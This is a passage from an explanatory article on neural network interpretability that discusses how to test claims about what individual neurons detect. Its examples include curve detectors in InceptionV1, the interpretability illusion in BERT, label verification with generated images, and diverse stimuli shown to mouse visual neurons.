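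Users usually have photographs as well as synthesized pictures. Photographs pass the similarity test automatically, and a single photograph of a dog on a carpet would distinguish the fur detector from the grass detector. Geirhos and colleagues answer that two simple functions could share their five or ten most activating photographs and still differ greatly on nearby inputs. That is correct for the top few photographs, but someone who has recorded activations for tens of thousands of photographs across the whole range can predict the responses to others they set aside and count the errors. The theorem gives no reason to expect those predictions to fail.

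If every furry animal in the collection stood on grass, the photographs wouldn't help us distinguish $f$ from $g$, but a synthesized image of fur without grass still would.

The theorems are compatible with the finding by Borowski and colleagues that people chose the right photograph 82% of the time after seeing synthesized pictures. That task was easier than the one in the theory, since the two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. Geirhos and colleagues say that a person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit a particular neuron, and that the same person would be wrong about its misleading partner. In practice, the person would make that mistake only if the partner occurs in a real network, so the experiment is evidence that at least some trained neurons are more regular than the worst case.

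It may be possible to tell which neurons these are. Geirhos and colleagues studied 84 InceptionV1 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people understood the pictures. For each unit, they started the search from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. The gradient of an affine function never turns. Units whose gradients turned less early in the search tended to be easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed almost no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and a correlation of −0.36 would leave most of the differences between units unexplained.

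### Would several different pictures help?

Neither the test nor the theorems deal directly with diversity objectives, so what follows is inference. For the fur and grass detectors, a second picture would help a great deal. Suppose the program has to make two images that differ as much as possible, each reaching at least 90% of the maximum. Fur alone gives 0.9 for $f$, so its pair could be fur with grass and fur without it. The pair for $g$ could be grass with and without fur. Fur would then appear in both pictures for $f$ and grass in both pictures for $g$, so the pairs would support different, correct descriptions of the two neurons.

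The argument depends on $f$ and $g$ being affine. A neuron could respond at 1 to fur with grass and at 0.9 to a thick coat of fur alone, but fall to 0 for any medium amount of fur. Its two pictures would look exactly like those for $f$. More pictures give the user more points with known activations, but without further restrictions, a function can take any values between those points. The points also all lie near the top of the activation range, because the method searches for strong activations. A diverse set therefore rules out some wrong descriptions of what excites a neuron strongly, but provides almost no information about moderate responses, which are much more common in photographs.

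If the search excites a neuron through combinations of activations that photographs don't produce, making six pictures instead of one may only give six examples of this. Geirhos and colleagues made their pictures one at a time, with no diversity objective, so their similarity scores don't show whether adding one would bring the pictures closer to photographs or move them further away. A large diversity weight seems more likely to move them further away, because the objective rewards differences whether or not they appear in any photograph.

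## How can a claim about a neuron be checked?

A feature visualization full of fur is a reason to suspect that the neuron detects fur. Checking this means predicting how a fur detector would respond to other images, then looking for cases where the neuron responds differently. A fur detector should respond to a fur coat on a hanger, and more to a furry dog than to a shaved one. If the neuron responds equally to both dogs, the label is wrong or incomplete. A vaguer label such as "animal texture" is harder to refute but less useful for predicting what the neuron will do.

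Tests on the visualizations, such as erasing an unexplained eye, cover only images that the search happened to produce. Testing a label also requires other images, including some that should not excite the neuron if the label is correct.

### Ten curve neurons in InceptionV1

One of the most thorough checks of this kind concerns ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors*, though they had expected to need only a week. The pictures show curves at a different angle for each neuron, and adding a diversity objective produced only more curves. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the neurons don't respond about equally to several unrelated things. But a neuron could still respond weakly to a second kind of image, which wouldn't appear in pictures made to maximize its activation.

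They separated four claims that people may have in mind when they call these neurons curve detectors. Each claim could fail in a different way:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Causality: the neuron responds to curves, and not to something that often accompanies them | It responds to clocks even without the curves |
| Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve | It ignores curves of some colours or sizes |
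| Purity: it has no second function | An unrelated kind of image also excites it, even weakly |
| Family: together the neurons cover all orientations | None of them responds to curves at some angle |

Several of the tests required work by hand, so the team ran those on one neuron, unit 379.

### Photographs across the whole range

Unit 379 averages about −200 before the network replaces negative values with zero, and it is active in only 11% of cases. The team sampled images at random from across the unit's full range of values. Strong responses came from curves at the preferred angle, and weaker ones came from imperfect curves. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45° away from the preferred angle.

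The negative values mean that the neuron responds less to a curve at the wrong angle than to no curve at all. We would not expect this from a neuron that responded to any smooth outline, and neither a synthesized picture nor a row of top photographs shows it.

Without seeing their activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. He had drawn equal numbers of images from activation bands 100 units wide. His labels separated clearly by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve.

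However, equal sampling hides how rare strong responses are. Most of the images he labelled as curves belong to the much larger group that activates the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors, so they did not estimate what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, they multiplied each activation $a$ by its frequency $p(a)$ to calculate how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves contribute 55%.

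The other 45% is the weakest point in the case for purity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. To look for curves the labeller had missed, they made a picture, for each image, of the activity in layer mixed3a that had driven unit 379. Many of these pictures showed faint curves. But mixed3a also contains curve detectors, so a picture made from its activity may show a curve even where the photograph hardly has one. Erasing the supposed curve from the photograph and measuring the activation again would be a more convincing test.

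The positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, activations above three times the average make up $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of all activations and contribute $4e^{-3}$, or about 20%, of the total output. Someone who looks only at these strongest activations therefore misses about 80% of the neuron's output.

### Drawn curves and angles

Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks. To rule out that the unit detects clocks, the team drew curves on a computer, which let them vary one property at a time. Simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings that raised it most had about the same angle and curvature as the synthesized picture. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, as expected if the unit responds to curves in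 general.

A rival hypothesis was that the neuron responds to any shape containing a line in the right orientation. It does respond somewhat to straight edges, which one can think of as curves with an infinite radius. To test this hypothesis, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line ran along the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the highest activation rose with each step. This "curve detector" thus prefers curves but also responds to other shapes.

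The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The pictures don't reveal this sensitivity. The label describes the neuron's typical behaviour but may not predict its response to a particular curve.

Drawn curves also test the claim that the whole family of single neurons covers every angle. The ten neurons left two large gaps and some smaller ones between their preferred angles. Other neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps. On the same test, some of the additional curve detectors that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders responded in the gaps. The claim therefore needs a qualification, which the test revealed only because it could contradict the claim.

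Drawings test only the variations the experimenter thought of. In the next layer, mixed4a, unit 406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it had puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, which explained the extra responses.

### The weights, and a copy built by hand

All these tests measure responses to chosen images. The weights show how the neuron produces its response, whatever the image. Before negative values become zero, the value of unit 379 is

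$$z=b+\sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ are the activations in mixed3a, $w_i$ are the weights on them and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_i h_i$ is the exact contribution of one input. If a clock excites the neuron, these products show whether the response came through channels that detect pieces of curve or through something else. A large positive weight on a channel for, say, dog ears would suggest a second function even if no dog had turned up in the sample.

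Olah and colleagues call a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. The circuit for the curve neurons helps explain why their visualizations show short lines sticking out from the curves at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, which a viewer could easily mistake for an artifact. An earlier layer contains neurons that detect an edge with such lines, and the network uses them to build its later curve detectors. The preference for the short lines therefore seems to be real, though the researchers don't know why the network has it. It may help with wheel spokes and clock markings, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to detect curves.

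Researchers can also test an explanation of a circuit by using it to build the circuit themselves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), many of the same researchers worked out how the network makes curve detectors from lines and edges. They then followed that explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, instead of training it. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and angles roughly as the trained ones do.

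This test is demanding because a wrong account of how the parts combine would probably have produced neurons that respond to the wrong things. The result shows that the explanation is enough to reproduce the behaviour on those drawings, but a cluttered photograph may also activate inputs that the explanation leaves out. A stricter test is to replace the trained neurons in the original network with the hand-built ones and measure how much the network's outputs change.

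### When the top examples mislead

Checking a synthesized picture against real examples is less safe than it seems, because a neuron's strongest examples depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in a language model whose final layer has 768 neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ones that activated each neuron most.

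The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one collection could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the others.

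Two annotators then looked for a common theme in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a theme in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron but in only 14% of the random sets, so the themes were mostly not imaginary. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different themes across the four collections, and random directions had themes about as often as neurons did, at 82%. The samples were small, with five to eight sets of neuron examples per collection.

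Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that the collections occupy different regions of activation space, so the same direction leads to different sentences in each. Another is that the annotators varied widely in how readily they found themes.

The third cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects. If one question about a song lies far out in some direction, other questions about songs lie near it and also score highly. The top ten then share a subject even if the neuron has no particular connection with songs. One question about a rap lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

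Part of the change in meaning may also come from comparing strong responses with moderate ones. When two collections were compared, the activation ranges of their top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other. That would not make the labels based on a single collection right, but it is another reason to report activations along with examples.

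Some patterns did hold in all four collections. For 915 common words and word pieces, the team checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.6% showed it in the same direction in all four. That is far more than chance would produce, so the neurons do carry some consistent information, though it differs from what people saw in the top sentences.

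*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes the result to mean that none of the themes reflects what a neuron encodes. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, since some trends held in all four collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which make one particular next word more likely may avoid the illusion, because their role should be the same in any context. In each case, the prompts that most activated these neurons came from at least two kinds of text. But the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations to future work.

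For image networks, the corresponding check is to repeat the search for top photographs in a collection unlike ImageNet, such as street scenes or medical images. A label is better supported if it fits the top photographs in several collections.

### Making new images from a label

If a label is right, new images of the thing it describes should excite the neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. The program first keeps only the neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is much higher than their median, since the others may have no clear preference. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 photographs with the strongest activation, crops them to the part that matters, and sorts the crops into clusters. CLIP then picks the two best-matching descriptions for each cluster from a fixed list.

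To test a description, a text-to-image model draws a set of $N$ new images $x_n$ from it. The score, called the activation rate, is the share that excites the neuron strongly:

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[a(x_n)>T\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds $T$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold $T$ is set so that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed it. For one neuron in ResNet-18, two descriptions both came from photographs that excite it strongly, but 98% of images of a "curly dense coat" exceeded the threshold, compared with 26% of images of "small round beards". Even the lower rate is far above the 1% expected from random photographs.

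For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average rate was 86.3%, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method, with the same list of descriptions. But Ji and colleagues discard every description that scores below the initial average and then recalculate the average. If four descriptions scored 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, this step would raise the average from 60% to 90% without improving any of them. The method reached 72.9% without the verification step, which is a fairer figure. Even this may make the method look better than it is, because the program has already left out neurons without a clear preference.

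Discarding bad labels is useful in itself, as long as readers know how many neurons end up without a label. But if images made from a description often excite a neuron, that shows only that such images are sufficient to excite it. The label "poodle" would also score well for a neuron that detects curly fur. Telling whether the neuron detects poodles or curly fur would require images of shaved poodles and curly-haired sheep.

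The result also depends on the image generator. A generator that always draws lawn mowers on grass can confirm the label "lawn mower" for a grass detector. A generator can also make a correct label fail by drawing the wrong thing. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated images looked quite unlike the satellite images. Someone therefore needs to look at the generated images before rejecting a label because of a low rate.

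*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) also tests claims about what suppresses a neuron. The study used models of cells in the monkey visual cortex, and a language model described what excites and what suppresses each cell. In area V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, images made from the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of 205 cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs. Images made from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In the primary visual cortex, the suppressing descriptions worked for only 56% of cells. All these responses are predictions from the same models that selected the photographs used to write the descriptions. If a model is wrong about a cell, the description and the test could both be wrong in the same way.

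### Showing diverse images to living neurons

Measurements on living animals avoid that problem. In the mouse study described earlier, Ding and colleagues recorded real responses to varied images that they had made on a model. The program that made the images minimized

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's response to image $x_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is its response to the single best image, and $d$ is the distance in pixels within the area the neuron responds to. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response, so higher responses don't improve it further. The team used the largest diversity weight $\lambda$ that kept every image above 85%, so strong images couldn't make up for a weak one.

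A person can look at a set of images made with a diversity objective and judge whether they seem related, but not whether the neuron responds strongly to all of them despite their differences. Running the images through the model again adds little, because the search already used the model's responses to make them. Recording from the neuron in the animal provides an independent test. If the search exploited a flaw in the model, the model would still predict strong responses to the images, but the real neuron should not respond strongly.

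The animals' average response fell somewhat short of the model's prediction. When the team showed ten of the images 20 times each, individual images typically produced an estimated 64% to 73% of the best image's response. Even 64% is unusual, since only 0.17% of the photograph crops that the team searched exceeded it in the model.

A neuron's steady response to varied images would mean little if the mice couldn't see the differences between them. To check, the researchers used the activity of the surrounding cells to guess which of two varied images a mouse was looking at. They were right 80% of the time, so the visual cortex did register the differences that left the single neuron's response steady.

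The more telling evidence comes from the control images, which show how easily the result could have been different. The table gives the measured response to each kind as a share of the response to the varied images:

| Images shown to the mice | Response |
|---|---|
| The best image, altered in random directions | 55% |
| Photographs similar to the best image | 63% |
| Crops of a single texture, filling the whole area | 31% |
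| A fixed pattern in one part and crops of a texture in the other | 86% |

The first two kinds excited the neurons less than the varied images did, even though they were closer, pixel by pixel, to the best image than any varied image was. The last two kinds test descriptions of the neurons. Ding and colleagues first modelled each neuron as responding to one texture, however it was shifted. That description failed for many neurons, and the description with a fixed part and a variable part did much better.

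They also changed the starting images, the model and the measure of difference, and got similar sets each time. This might not hold elsewhere, since Tausani and colleagues found that the measure strongly affected which differences appeared in pictures from an artificial network.

An element that has no effect on a neuron's response would still pass the recording test, just as an extra eye can leave a fur channel's activation unchanged. To test whether the response depends on part of an image, researchers have to remove that part. When Ding and colleagues blanked out the fixed part of the best image, the response fell to 74%, and when they blanked out the variable part, it fell to 33%. The neurons depended more on the variable part, although someone who saw only the diverse set might have dismissed it as filler because its content changed from one image to the next.
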